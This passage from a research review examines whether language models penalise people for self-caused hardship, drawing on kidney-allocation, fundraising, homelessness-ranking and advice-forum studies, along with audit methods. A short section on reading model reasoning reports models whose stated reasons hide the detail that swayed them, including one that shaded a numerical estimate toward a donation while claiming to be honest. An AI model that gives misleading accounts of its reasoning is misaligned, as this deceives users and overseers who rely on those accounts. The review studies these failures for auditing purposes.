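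A model that always picks the first letter will choose each tenant half the time if the auditor swaps the order, and will look impartial. Auditors should therefore report how many choices flipped with the order, as well as the average. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes showing both orders as standard practice, and notes that order and wording also sway people's moral judgments. With longer lists, auditors need to rotate the options. *CCD-Bench* (2025) rotated ten options and found that position had only negligible effects overall, although the first option was still chosen slightly more often.

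The wording of a yes-or-no question can also affect the result. Suppose a model answers yes 30% of the time to "Do you approve of giving the fired tenant less?" and no 90% of the time to "Do you oppose giving the fired tenant less?" (these figures are also invented). Support for the smaller award is 30% by the first question and 90% by the second. The average is 60%, and the 60-point difference comes from the wording.

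Huang separated three causes of such differences: a pull towards the word "yes" or "no", a pull towards the option printed first or last, and a pull towards approving or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Reversing the questions and the printed order separates the first two. To isolate the third, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label meant approval. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of 0.91 towards "no", with 0.70 due to the word and 0.21 to its position. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the reversed questions but had a pull of 0.42 towards approval, which an auditor who only reversed the questions would have missed.

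Free text avoids much of this. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify them. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with a separate measure based on numerical ratings.

The choice of moral terms can also affect the result. Hosseini and colleagues found that models were much less willing than people to say a patient was "at fault" for missing out on a kidney, while people responded similarly to "at fault" and "responsible". An audit that used only one of these terms could make a model look lenient or close to human opinion, depending on the term.

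### Asking about blame first

If a model is asked who is to blame and then asked for the award, its first answer can affect the second. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted either "Yes" or "No" as a model's earlier answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked something else about chess. Across 22 models and 3,600 pairs of questions, the inserted word shifted the later answers, towards the same answer for some pairs and away from it for others. Armstrong's questions were not about aid, so we don't know how large the effect would be for rent awards, or whether stating that the tenant is to blame would make a model harsher or more generous.

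Hosseini and colleagues asked models about responsibility before allocation, as the study of people had, and kept the earlier answers in the conversation. They then asked each question again on its own and got much the same results, so the order doesn't explain their findings. An auditor who can't do a second run should ask for the allocation first.

### Cues that carry other information

A responsibility cue can also suggest race or class. In the British sanctions experiment, people who read that a claimant came from a council estate thought the same conduct showed less effort. The hiring study with realistic prompts found that models could infer race from a candidate's college. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and found that bias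 grew when models compared the two directly. If an auditor writes the fired tenant's letter in a rougher style, the gap in awards may reflect how the tenant writes.

The two letters should therefore match in job, wage, neighbourhood and style, and the auditor should ask the model, in a separate session, to guess each tenant's background. Even then, drinking is an awkward cue because it suggests illness and carries a stigma. Testing other causes, such as oversleeping or ignoring warnings, would show whether the model penalises fault in general. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated part of this work by having one model edit the applications and another reject edits that changed more than the intended detail.

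A single writer's habits can also shape the result. Lukk wrote all the letters by hand to keep models' biases out of the test and averaged over 15 scenarios, but acknowledges that wording choices may still explain part of the effects. If one writer makes every laid-off tenant sound a little more likeable, adding more stories by that writer won't help. It would be better to use several writers who don't know what the audit is for.

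### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An explicit desert judgment is easy to spot there, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model isn't making such judgments.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, looking for details that changed decisions but that the models seldom gave as reasons. A sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical figures, it called the debt ratio too risky in one and acceptable in the other. A model could likewise describe the same $900 debt as manageable for the laid-off tenant and hopeless for the fired one, and each explanation would look sensible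 on its own.

A model can even write that it is being unbiased while a bias affects its answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and mentioned that a good cause would get a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, just below a threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly writing that it was giving its honest best figure. Qwen models more often wrote openly that they were aiming for the donation. In both studies, the researchers found the bias by comparing paired prompts, which is a good reason to use written reasoning only as a supplement. It is still useful for catching misunderstandings, such as a model assuming that the fired tenant has savings.

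### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict facts about a story from those numbers, such as whether a person could have prevented the harm. If the probe works on new stories, the information is present in the model, even if the model's written answers don't reflect it.

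Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used probes to study judgments of responsibility and blame. Some of their stories came from templates. In one, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader and a soldier know that workers are cleaning inside one of them, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader orders a strike on that building. Other stories were rewritten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Two psychology experts rated how responsible and how blameworthy the people in the stories were, on a four-step scale from "no" to "high". The researchers kept the 7,639 questions, in English and Chinese, on which the experts agreed.

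The first step was to compare the answers of 32 models with the experts' labels. Grok-4.3, the best overall, matched 58% of the labels. The average model matched 43% of the labels for responsibility and 40% of those for blame.

The researchers then probed five small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for five features of each story: whether the person acted intentionally, acted voluntarily, could foresee the harm, could control it, and had an obligation to prevent it. For the template stories, they tested each probe on a type of event that was not in its training data. Probes for intention and obligation approached 90% accuracy in the better models, where chance was 50%. Results for control varied more between models. Probes trained on scrambled labels stayed near chance. In most layers of the three larger models, the real probes also beat classifiers given only the text, so they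 were probably detecting more than telltale words.

A model might hold information that it never uses, so Yu and colleagues also changed each model's internal state just before it gave its rating, pushing it in the direction that the probe associated with more of a feature, such as control. They predicted that strengthening any of the five features would raise ratings of responsibility and blame, and that weakening it would lower them. A setting passed if ratings moved as predicted on significantly more than half of the questions, compared with no change, a random change, and a change based on scrambled labels. About 60% of the way through the network, 33 of 50 combinations of model, feature and type of judgment passed. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame. Control passed least often, and only in isolated layers.

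This is a problem for using probes on the two tenants, because whether the fired tenant could control the drinking is central to most accounts of desert. Failing the test doesn't prove that the models ignored control, but the method is weakest on the feature a desert audit most needs to measure. The features also tend to occur together in stories, and the researchers could only partly separate them, so pushing a model towards obligation may have changed something else as well. Their significance tests treated questions about the same story as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

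The study also did not ask the models to divide anything. A closer test would be to weaken a model's representation of control while it awards rent money, then check whether the gap between the tenants' awards shrinks. Outsiders could try this only on models whose internals they can access, which rules out most leading commercial models.

### What an audit must report

Before claiming that a model makes desert judgments, an audit should report:

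- the decision, the exact prompts, the form of answer and the version of the model
- the effect of fault with need, prospects and entitlement held equal, along with the model's own estimates of need and prospects
- the number of separate stories and writers, with margins of error based on stories and not on repeated runs
- results for both orders, for more than one wording, and for obvious and disguised prompts
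- what the model infers about race and class from each cue
- whether any question about blame came before the decision
- people's answers to the same prompts, if the audit claims that the model is harsher or kinder than people are

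## Do models act on desert when they divide money, organs and housing?

In large experiments published in 2026, models gave less money to people who seemed to have caused their own trouble. But when two patients needed the same kidney, most models chose at random instead of favouring the patient who had done nothing to cause the illness. In an earlier study of housing for homeless people, models' rankings were too unstable to attribute to any principle.

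### Two patients and one kidney

Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each story describes two patients who need the same kidney, and whoever misses out stays on dialysis and will probably die within a year. The patients are alike except that Patient B drinks heavily, takes drugs, smokes or eats badly, any of which can damage the kidneys.

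In one set of stories, Patient A has already been chosen because of Patient B's behaviour. Models rated Patient B's responsibility from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and the researchers compared these ratings with people's ratings from an earlier study.

| Is Patient B responsible for... | People | Models with extended reasoning | Models without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the behaviour? | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
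| the kidney failure? | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| not getting the kidney? | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The average rating for the behaviour itself was 4.43 across all 19 model configurations and 4.42 among people. Both groups also held Patient B less responsible for missing out on the kidney if the patient had stopped after the diagnosis, by 0.89 points among models and 0.79 among people. Stopping hardly changed the ratings for the behaviour, which was already in the past.

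Another set of stories was about who should get the kidney. In every story, Patient B has stopped the past behaviour, is unlikely to relapse, and has the same prospects of recovery and life expectancy as Patient A. The patients differ only in their past behaviour, so this is a much cleaner test of desert than a pair of letters about rent. The options were Patient A, Patient B or a random choice. People chose Patient A 67.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% for models with extended reasoning and 24.7% for the other models. Across all model configurations, about 83% of answers favoured a random choice.

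Models also tended to agree that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, rating that statement 5.6 on a seven-point scale. People averaged 3.9, just below the neutral midpoint, even though two-thirds of their choices were consistent with deciding that way. The models' ratings fit their choices better, and both match the lottery version of neutrality about desert.

The preference for a random choice doesn't depend much on what the option is called. In a smaller test, five models chose it 79% of the time when it read "decide randomly", 78% for "leave it to chance" and 74% for "flip a coin". When the option was "decline to choose", the figure fell to 59%. Most of these answers therefore seem to show a preference for equal chances and not just a way to avoid answering.

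The other questions in the session affect the answers more. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a fresh session, without the model's earlier answers, random choices fell from 83% to 64%, and models chose Patient A and Patient B each more often. Random choice was still the most common answer, but 64% is a better guide to what a doctor would get from asking the question once.

### Exceptions, ignorance and other illnesses

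Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never chose randomly, which made it harsher than people. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of cases, compared with 3.2% for people. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose Patient A 32.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 1.7% of the time with it. A few models like these account for most of the 24.7% average rate of choosing Patient A. In five of the seven model families tested both with and without extended reasoning, the rate was 5% or less in both modes.

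The stories also varied whether the patients knew that the behaviour could cause kidney failure. In some they knew, in others they didn't know but could easily have found out, and in others they had no easy way of finding out. Models rated the first two cases similarly. But when the patients had no easy way of finding out, the models' average rating of Patient B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 to 2.08 on the seven-point scale, and their rating of fault for missing out fell from 3.82 to 1.45. People's ratings changed by at most 0.61 points on any question.

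Models also picked Patient A less often when neither patient could have known the risk (7.5%) than when both had known it (24.2%). Among people, the share fell only from about 71% to 62%. The models are closer than people to Cohen's view that a choice is less genuine when the chooser lacked relevant information. They are also not completely neutral about fault, since their choices changed when Patient B became less blameworthy.

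Hosseini and colleagues added patients who had been told, wrongly, that the behaviour was safe. Models treated them much like patients who had no access to the facts. It made almost no difference whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI system.

To test whether kidneys were a special case, the researchers wrote two similar stories about smokers who needed other treatments. In one, a costly new drug could extend a lung cancer patient's life by up to ten weeks. In the other, two patients with arthritis needed a hip replacement. Smoking hadn't caused the arthritis, but it raised the risk of infection and slow healing after surgery. Models chose the non-smoker 12% of the time for the lung treatment, 16% for the kidney and 23% for the hip.

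The differences between the three illnesses were not statistically significant, and the rise for hips came from a few models. Claude Haiku 4.5, without extended reasoning, always chose randomly for kidneys and lungs but picked the non-smoker in 85% of hip cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 33% to 73%. Models held smokers far less responsible for their arthritis (1.75 out of 5) than for their kidney failure (3.77), so if these two models were penalising fault, they should have been more lenient about hips. They were probably responding to the surgical risk, which is a forward-looking reason. No people answered the lung and hip questions, so this part of the study can't compare models with people.

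### What the models wrote about the kidney

For five configurations, the researchers also collected 450 samples of written reasoning or explanations. GPT-5.5 chose randomly every time, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 41% of the time. In 279 cases, the model rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose randomly. In 97% of those, the text acknowledged the responsibility but gave fairness or equal treatment as a reason to set it aside. Arguments that responsibility should affect the decision were rare. They appeared mostly in DeepSeek's reasoning and were usually then rejected.

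Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable commitment to fair procedure. The written reasons show that the models hadn't overlooked Patient B's responsibility, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the choice. A simple keyword program sorted most of the texts, and a model that has chosen a random draw will almost inevitably mention fairness when it explains why. The GPT models supplied only an explanation, because OpenAI doesn't reveal their full reasoning. A stable commitment should also carry over to other scarce goods, but the models don't show it when they divide money.

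### Dividing $10,000

Lukk studied almost 1.3 million real campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe, then wrote requests for 15 situations, five each about medical bills, rent and education. Each situation had five alternative explanations of its cause. Combining these with names that suggested one of four racial groups and one of two genders produced 600 requests.

In one situation, a tenant has no car, can't get to work without one, and is two months behind on rent. One version doesn't explain why the tenant has no car. In three others, an accident wrecked it, it broke down after the tenant put off having the engine checked, or the tenant crashed it while driving drunk. The fifth also involves drunk driving, but the tenant takes responsibility and has started counselling. The tenant's position is otherwise much the same in all five, although a drunk-driving conviction could bring costs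 that the letter doesn't mention.

To measure the effect of the cause, the 14 models divided $10,000 among five such requests, so an equal share was $2,000.

| Comparison | Average difference in award | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cause over self-caused | $469 | $336 to $603 |
| Self-caused over stigmatised | $691 | $543 to $840 |
| Stigmatised with signs of recovery over stigmatised without | $795 | $355 to $1,234 |

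The last interval is wide because of Grok 4.20, which gave people who described recovery an extra $3,508. The other 13 models averaged about $586. When models ranked the five requests instead of dividing money, each of the three differences came to slightly more than one place. The order of the causes is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts, which changed considerably when Lukk reworded the instructions.

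More capable models generally followed this order more closely. Lukk scored each model by the average gap between causes, measured in standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.33 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.30, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.46. But in the kidney study's written explanations, the most advanced models chose randomly 98% of the time and the lighter ones 72%. Greater capability seems to make models more sensitive to fault in one task and less in the other, which is hard to explain if better models simply apply a single principle more faithfully.

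Race made far less difference than the cause of the trouble. The racial gap was $36 in obvious tests and $121 in disguised ones, while the gap between outside and stigmatised causes was $1,160. Even this comparison overstates the influence of race, because the racial figures count gaps in either direction, while the differences between causes ran the same way for almost every model. A charity that used matched letters to check its model only for racial bias could find equal shares throughout and miss the largest difference in how the model treats applicants.

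The models in the money study favour the same kinds of claimants as the public does, but the study has no human baseline, so we can't say whether they are harsher or more generous. Someone who wants models to follow the public therefore can't tell from this result whether $1,160 is too much or too little.

### Ranking homeless households

Homelessness services face a problem like the rent fund's, but they have official rules for setting priorities. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions in St. Louis, where services use questionnaires to score how vulnerable each household is and aim to help the most vulnerable first. One questionnaire asks whether drinking or drugs have affected the person's housing. Because it measures vulnerability, drinking could move people up the queue in St. Louis, though it costs them money in Lukk's test.

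In the simpler of two tasks, eight models decided which household in each of ten pairs would get a longer stay with intensive support and which would get a place in an emergency shelter. When they saw only a forecast of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, seven models favoured the lower-risk household, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the higher-risk one. When they saw only household details, such as income, disability and number of children, individual models favoured the lower-risk household in some pairs and the higher-risk one in others, but usually gave the same answer when asked about a pair again. Untrained people had behaved similarly in an earlier experiment.

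The harder task used real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To protect these people's privacy, Pokharel and colleagues used two small models that could run on the researchers' own computers, one from the Llama family and one from DeepSeek. Each model judged which of two households was more vulnerable, for about 40% of all possible pairs, and an algorithm turned those judgments into a full ranking. They did this twice with each model. The table shows how well the two rankings from the same model agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

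| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Comparing only some of the pairs can't explain much of the difference between runs. Each single adult was still compared with about 130 others, which would be enough to produce similar rankings if the judgments were consistent. A household's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the service used. The rankings agreed no better with two official scoring systems (correlations between −0.20 and 0.22) than with each other.

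The rankings were also poor at predicting whom caseworkers had helped. For single adults, the main official score ranked someone who received intensive housing above someone who didn't about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did so between 51% and 62% of the time. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than guessing, partly because decisions depend on what housing is available that day.

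This study didn't vary a responsibility cue, so it can't show whether models penalise fault. Having been in jail or prison more than ten times was among the most influential answers in one Llama ranking and one DeepSeek ranking of single adults, but it raised people's rank in one and lowered it in the other. An auditor who saw only one of these rankings could easily have mistaken noise for a settled judgment about what offenders deserve. Both models are far weaker than those in the kidney and money studies, so current models may not be this inconsistent.

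### Why models draw lots for kidneys but not for money

In both 2026 experiments, models could treat people equally, either by choosing randomly who got a kidney or by giving everyone $2,000. They usually chose randomly for kidneys, but when requests for money differed in their cause, the typical model gave everyone the same amount only about 3% of the time. The contrast can't be due to the studies testing different models, because Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in both and showed it too. Without extended reasoning, it chose randomly for every smoker who needed a kidney, but gave more money to people with better causes, by an average of 0.79 standard deviations.

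The conflict comes partly, but not entirely, from comparing unlike people. Patient B had given up the harmful behaviour before anyone decided who should get the kidney. The nearest equivalent in the money study is someone with a stigmatised cause who has started to recover. That person got $365 less than someone with an outside cause ($469 + $691 − $795), rather than $1,160 less. The typical gap is probably larger than $365, because Grok 4.20 added an unusually large amount for recovery, which lowers the average gap.

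#### Medical norms

Models' training data includes a great deal of medical ethics, which commonly holds that doctors should treat patients without judging them. That might explain why models draw lots for kidneys. But a medical setting isn't enough by itself, since in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) models favoured lighter drinkers and rarely flipped a coin. The risk of death doesn't fully explain the random choices either, because most models still chose randomly when the treatment was a new hip. A third of Lukk's situations were about medical bills, and if models follow medical norms, the gaps should be smaller there than for rent. The published results combine the three kinds of request, but Lukk has released the models' answers, so this could be checked without a new experiment.

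#### Equal prospects

In the kidney stories, models are told that both patients will do equally well. The requests for money don't include this information, so models may be predicting how well each person will do. The hip cases support this explanation, as does the extra money for people in recovery. In the housing study, most models also favoured the lower-risk household when they had only a forecast to go on.

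Tenants' prospects are a less obvious reason for the $469 gap between trouble with an outside cause and trouble the tenant caused. A tenant who neglected a car's engine is in nearly the same position as one whose car was wrecked in an accident. A model might infer that the first tenant is careless and likely to get into trouble again, but one missed repair is weak evidence of that. The gap also grew most when Lukk asked who was most deserving, which a difference in prospects doesn't easily explain.

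#### Stigma

Heavy drinking and drug use carry a stigma, and people whose problems had these causes got the least money. Yet in the kidney study, models made the same choices whether Patient B had drunk, smoked or taken drugs, so stigma doesn't always lead to a penalty. It also can't explain the $469 gap, because neither cause in that comparison is especially shameful. Stigma may make a penalty larger when a model already has another reason to impose one.

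#### Fear that the money will be wasted

Unlike a kidney, rent money can be spent on something else, such as drink. A model might therefore hold back cash from a drinker even if it expected both the drinker and the other tenant to stay housed. This would explain why counselling helps applicants so much. This explanation is much less plausible for someone who quit a job to look for a better one, yet that person also received less money than a laid-off worker.

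#### The form of the question

The kidney prompt listed a random choice as one of three answers. The money prompt asked models to write their own division according to "funding priority", and its example gave the five requests unequal amounts of $3,000, $2,500, $2,000, $1,500 and $1,000. Listing an equal option can affect what models choose. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the division that left everyone equally satisfied when it was listed as an option, but rarely came up with one themselves.

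The wording of a question can also change the standard a model applies. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had models play one of four pirates sharing a treasure. When the models could see everyone's share and were asked whether their own was acceptable, three models reasoned mostly about whether they had received a fair fraction or envied anyone. When they were asked whether to swap with another pirate, their reasoning shifted to their own gain. Similarly, asking about "funding priority" may lead a model to look for reasons to rank some requests above others, while asking "who should receive the kidney?" leaves it free to conclude that there is no reason to prefer one patient.

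Form can't be the whole explanation, though. With the same instructions and a similarly uneven example, models almost always gave equal shares to requests that differed only in race or gender. When asked to rank two requests that differed only in gender, they gave both the same rank about 14% of the time, even though the prompt asked for an order. An equal split of the money also only required writing $2,000 five times, which is much easier than the divisions that Hosseini and Khanna studied. Models can treat requests equally, but in the money task they evidently give unequal shares because the causes of people's need differ.

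Of these explanations, equal prospects has the most support, though the form of the question probably contributes too. If that is right, much of the gap in awards reflects a forecast about the applicants rather than a judgment of what they deserve. This would be less worrying to a defender of neutrality who objects only to penalizing people for their past. But no study has varied only the stated prospects in a request for money.

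### An experiment that would decide

The kidney and money studies differ in so many ways that more tests of either kind won't settle the question. A better experiment would start with a single choice between two people, one blameless and one at fault. In half the stories, both people need a kidney, and in the other half, both need the last grant that can stop an eviction. The grant can't be divided, so like the kidney, it must go to one person.

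Researchers would then vary four other things independently:

- The prompt either states that both people have equal prospects or doesn't mention prospects.
- The person at fault was either careless in an ordinary way or did something stigmatised, such as taking drugs.
- The model either chooses between the first person, the second person and a random draw, or divides 100 lottery tickets between the two people.
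- In the eviction stories, the grant goes either to the tenant in cash or straight to the landlord.

The tickets make the two forms of answer comparable. Giving each person 50 tickets is the same as choosing a random draw, but the model has to produce the equal split itself. There are eight versions of the kidney story and 16 of the eviction story, and each explanation predicts a different pattern.

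| If this is the main reason | The person at fault should do worse... |
|---|---|
| Medical norms | for the grant but not for the kidney, even when prospects are equal |
| Equal prospects | for both resources, but only when the prompt doesn't mention prospects |
| Stigma | after drug use but not after ordinary carelessness |
| Fear of waste | when the tenant gets cash but not when the landlord does |
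| The form of the question | when dividing tickets but not when choosing from a list |

Suppose a model gives the blameless tenant 70 tickets when the prompt doesn't mention the tenants' prospects, and 52 when it says they are equal. Prospects would account for 18 of the 20 tickets above an even split. If the figure stayed at 70 and the model treated the statement about prospects as true, a difference in expected prospects could not explain the gap. If it also stayed at 70 when the money went to the landlord and the fault was an ordinary one, desert would be the most natural remaining explanation. More than one factor may affect the split, so researchers should also look for combinations, such as a penalty for drug use that appears only when the tenant gets cash.

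The experiment would need many different stories, a separate question to check that models accept the prospects stated in the prompt, and a sample of people answering the same prompts. People favoured the blameless patient in two-thirds of their choices even when prospects were equal, so they may penalise fault for its own sake where most models don't. Nobody yet knows whether people and models differ in the same way when they divide money.

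## Do models judge desert when they give advice and moderate content?

A chatbot that advises tenants one at a time has no fund to divide among them, but it can still treat the fired tenant worse by reproaching them or giving less useful help. A user who asks whether they were in the wrong has invited a judgment, so the objection that a chatbot has no standing to judge is weak in that case, but the verdict can still be unfair. Most of the research concerns verdicts that users have asked for.

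### Verdicts that users ask for

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers answer that the fault lies with the poster, the other person, both or neither, or they ask for more information. Researchers write matched versions of these posts and ask models for verdicts. The posts are more realistic than invented dilemmas, but each gives only the poster's side, and the forum is in English and largely Western. Finding someone at fault is only part of judging desert, because it doesn't settle whether that person should get less of anything.

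Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how much models' verdicts depend on how people tell their stories. They took 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had one model rewrite each in 11 ways without changing the conflict. Four other models, all since overtaken by newer ones, judged the originals and the rewrites. Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than chance variation, since 8.3% varied when the models judged the same text three times. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3%.

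| Original verdict | Verdicts that flipped after a rewrite |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Poster at fault | 29.8% |
| Other person at fault | 8.9% |

These figures are uncertain because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Elsewhere, it gives the rate for "no one at fault" as 30.2%. The rates in the table also imply an overall rate of at least 18%, since more than half of the original verdicts blamed the other person, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva report 12.4%. The safest conclusion is that verdicts blaming the other person are the most stable.

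Adding a line of self-criticism, such as "I feel like I messed up here", flipped 10.5% of verdicts, which is not much above chance variation. The direction of the flips is more informative, but the paper gives it only for self-criticism combined with two similar edits. In those, posters say that friends disapproved or admit they have done the same thing before. When the three edits changed whether the poster was to blame, they added blame 1,931 times and removed it 601 times.

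Self-justification didn't help posters either. It flipped 11.0% of verdicts and raised the share of posters found at fault by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, but blamed him when he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The edit also removed his expression of doubt, and the models may have reacted to that. If the same pattern holds for the fired tenant, both an apology and a denial could attract more blame than a plain account of the facts.

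### Whose gender matters

Verdicts also depend on who the people are. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 two-person conflicts from the same forum, keeping only posts where at least 70% of readers agreed on whether the poster was at fault. GPT-4o then rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of man or woman as the poster and the other person, and four models judged whether the poster was at fault.

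| Model | Share of posters blamed | Odds of blame if the poster is a woman | Odds of blame if the other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 35% lower | 9.2 times as high |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 52% lower | 8.1 times as high |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4% | 26% lower | 3.5 times as high |
| Qwen-32B | 25% | 9% lower | 2.7 times as high |

The models were more lenient towards women who posted, but much harsher towards posters whose conduct affected a woman. Odds can make the effect sound larger than it is. Multiplying the odds of blaming a poster by 9.2 raises a 1% chance of blame to about 8.5%, and a 50% chance to about 90%. Most posts are clear enough that changing a person's gender doesn't affect the verdict. Swapping the gender flipped between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model.

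In romantic conflicts, changing one partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, or the reverse. When Sharma and colleagues left those conflicts out, the odds of blame were still higher if the other person was a woman, but only about two to four times as high. Much of the effect in the table may therefore come from how models view couples.

A flip towards blame can be correct. Forum readers had found the poster at fault in 44% of the cases where Llama added blame because the other person was a woman, compared with 17% of the cases where its verdict stayed the same. Where readers found fault, the model may have been too lenient when the other person was a man. But judging the poster differently because of the other person's gender is unfair, whichever verdict is right.

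The models also rated the other person on scales from 1 to 10. They rated women slightly higher than men for harm suffered and sympathy, and 0.34 to 0.55 points lower for responsibility, although the women and men had behaved in the same way. Class affected the public's judgments similarly in the British sanctions experiment. This should trouble a luck egalitarian who wants models to weigh responsibility, because the models' estimates of responsibility are already biased.

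*Born With a Silver Spoon?* (Singh, Keshari and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 judged poor people who break rules harshly. In one case, a homeless man shelters in a bookshop during a storm and the owner calls the police, and the question was which of them is in the wrong. GPT-4 sided with the poor person in 157 of 3,000 cases, or about 5%. Two people from poorer backgrounds did so in 36% of their answers, and two from richer backgrounds in 47%. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the question did not allow the answer that neither person was wrong.

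Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) tested claims about desert directly in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*. They asked nine models whether sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" were fair. The models favoured non-binary people and disfavoured men. However, the researchers marked gender with phrases such as "as a man", which can make gender sound like part of the reason for the raise. A model that calls such a sentence unfair may be rejecting a bad argument rather than disfavouring men.

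### Credit for being a victim

The laid-off tenant may benefit from a related bias. Psychologists have found that people rate victims as more moral than others who behaved the same way. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested models for this bias with a story about Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Five models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales, ten times per version.

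| | iPad returned | iPad broken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | +1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | +1.4 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | +0.5 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | | | +0.5 |

Lucia acts the same way in both versions, so she did nothing to earn the higher rating. But only one story was tested, so the result could depend on its details, and the people in the earlier experiment read a different story.

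Liu also tested a case of sexual assault. In earlier research, people gave victims less moral credit if they had at first consented to intimacy. The two models that answered both versions of the case, with and without initial consent, gave the victim the top score of 9.0 each time. They showed no sign of the difference found in people, though a small one could be missed because the scale goes no higher.

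If a model responds more warmly to the laid-off tenant, it may be favoring a victim rather than penalizing the fired tenant. A third letter that leaves out why the job ended would help to tell these apart. The model is favoring the victim if it treats this third tenant like the fired one, and penalizing fault if it treats them like the laid-off one.

### When nobody demands a verdict

Models assign blame much less often when the prompt doesn't require a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva selected 1,200 of their posts and rewrites, balanced across the four main verdicts. When the prompt required a label, the models put the fault on the poster alone 38.2% of the time. When the prompt contained only the story, the figure fell to 9.2%, and 21% of replies to unedited posts contained no verdict. Most replies offered support and practical advice.

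Some of that drop may be measurement error. Another model sorted the free replies into verdicts, and in a check against human readers, it found no verdict in 40% of replies, while the readers found none in 15% to 19%. The posts also usually ended by asking who was at fault, so this did not test whether models assign blame unasked. If anything, it suggests that models tend to withhold blame even when people ask for a judgment. Developers' instructions not to lecture users may be part of the reason.

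Addiction is a harder test because everyday language about it is full of judgment. *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*, a press release from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, reports that its researchers gave 14 models 60 prompts about alcohol and drug use. Doctors found stigmatising terms in 35.4% of the answers, and in 6.3% when the prompt included instructions designed to prevent them. The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* adds that labels such as "addict" were particularly common when the user's question contained them.

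In another test, chatbots did much better. In *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026) simulated a week of conversations between a drinker and each of seven chatbots, using 25 messages based on real Reddit posts. Four clinicians judged that all seven avoided stigmatising or judgmental language. They rated the chatbots' empathy at 4.6 out of 5 on average, but the quality of their information at only 2.7.

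The two studies' results probably differ because they measured different things. The hospital's doctors worked from guidelines that count "alcoholism" and "habit" as stigmatising, but a reply can use either word without blaming anyone. The clinicians read whole conversations with someone who was asking for help. That study is closer to what the fired tenant would experience, and it gives little sign of reproach. The poor information isn't evidence of a penalty either, because the study had no comparison group of users with a less stigmatised problem.

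### Avoiding someone without blaming them

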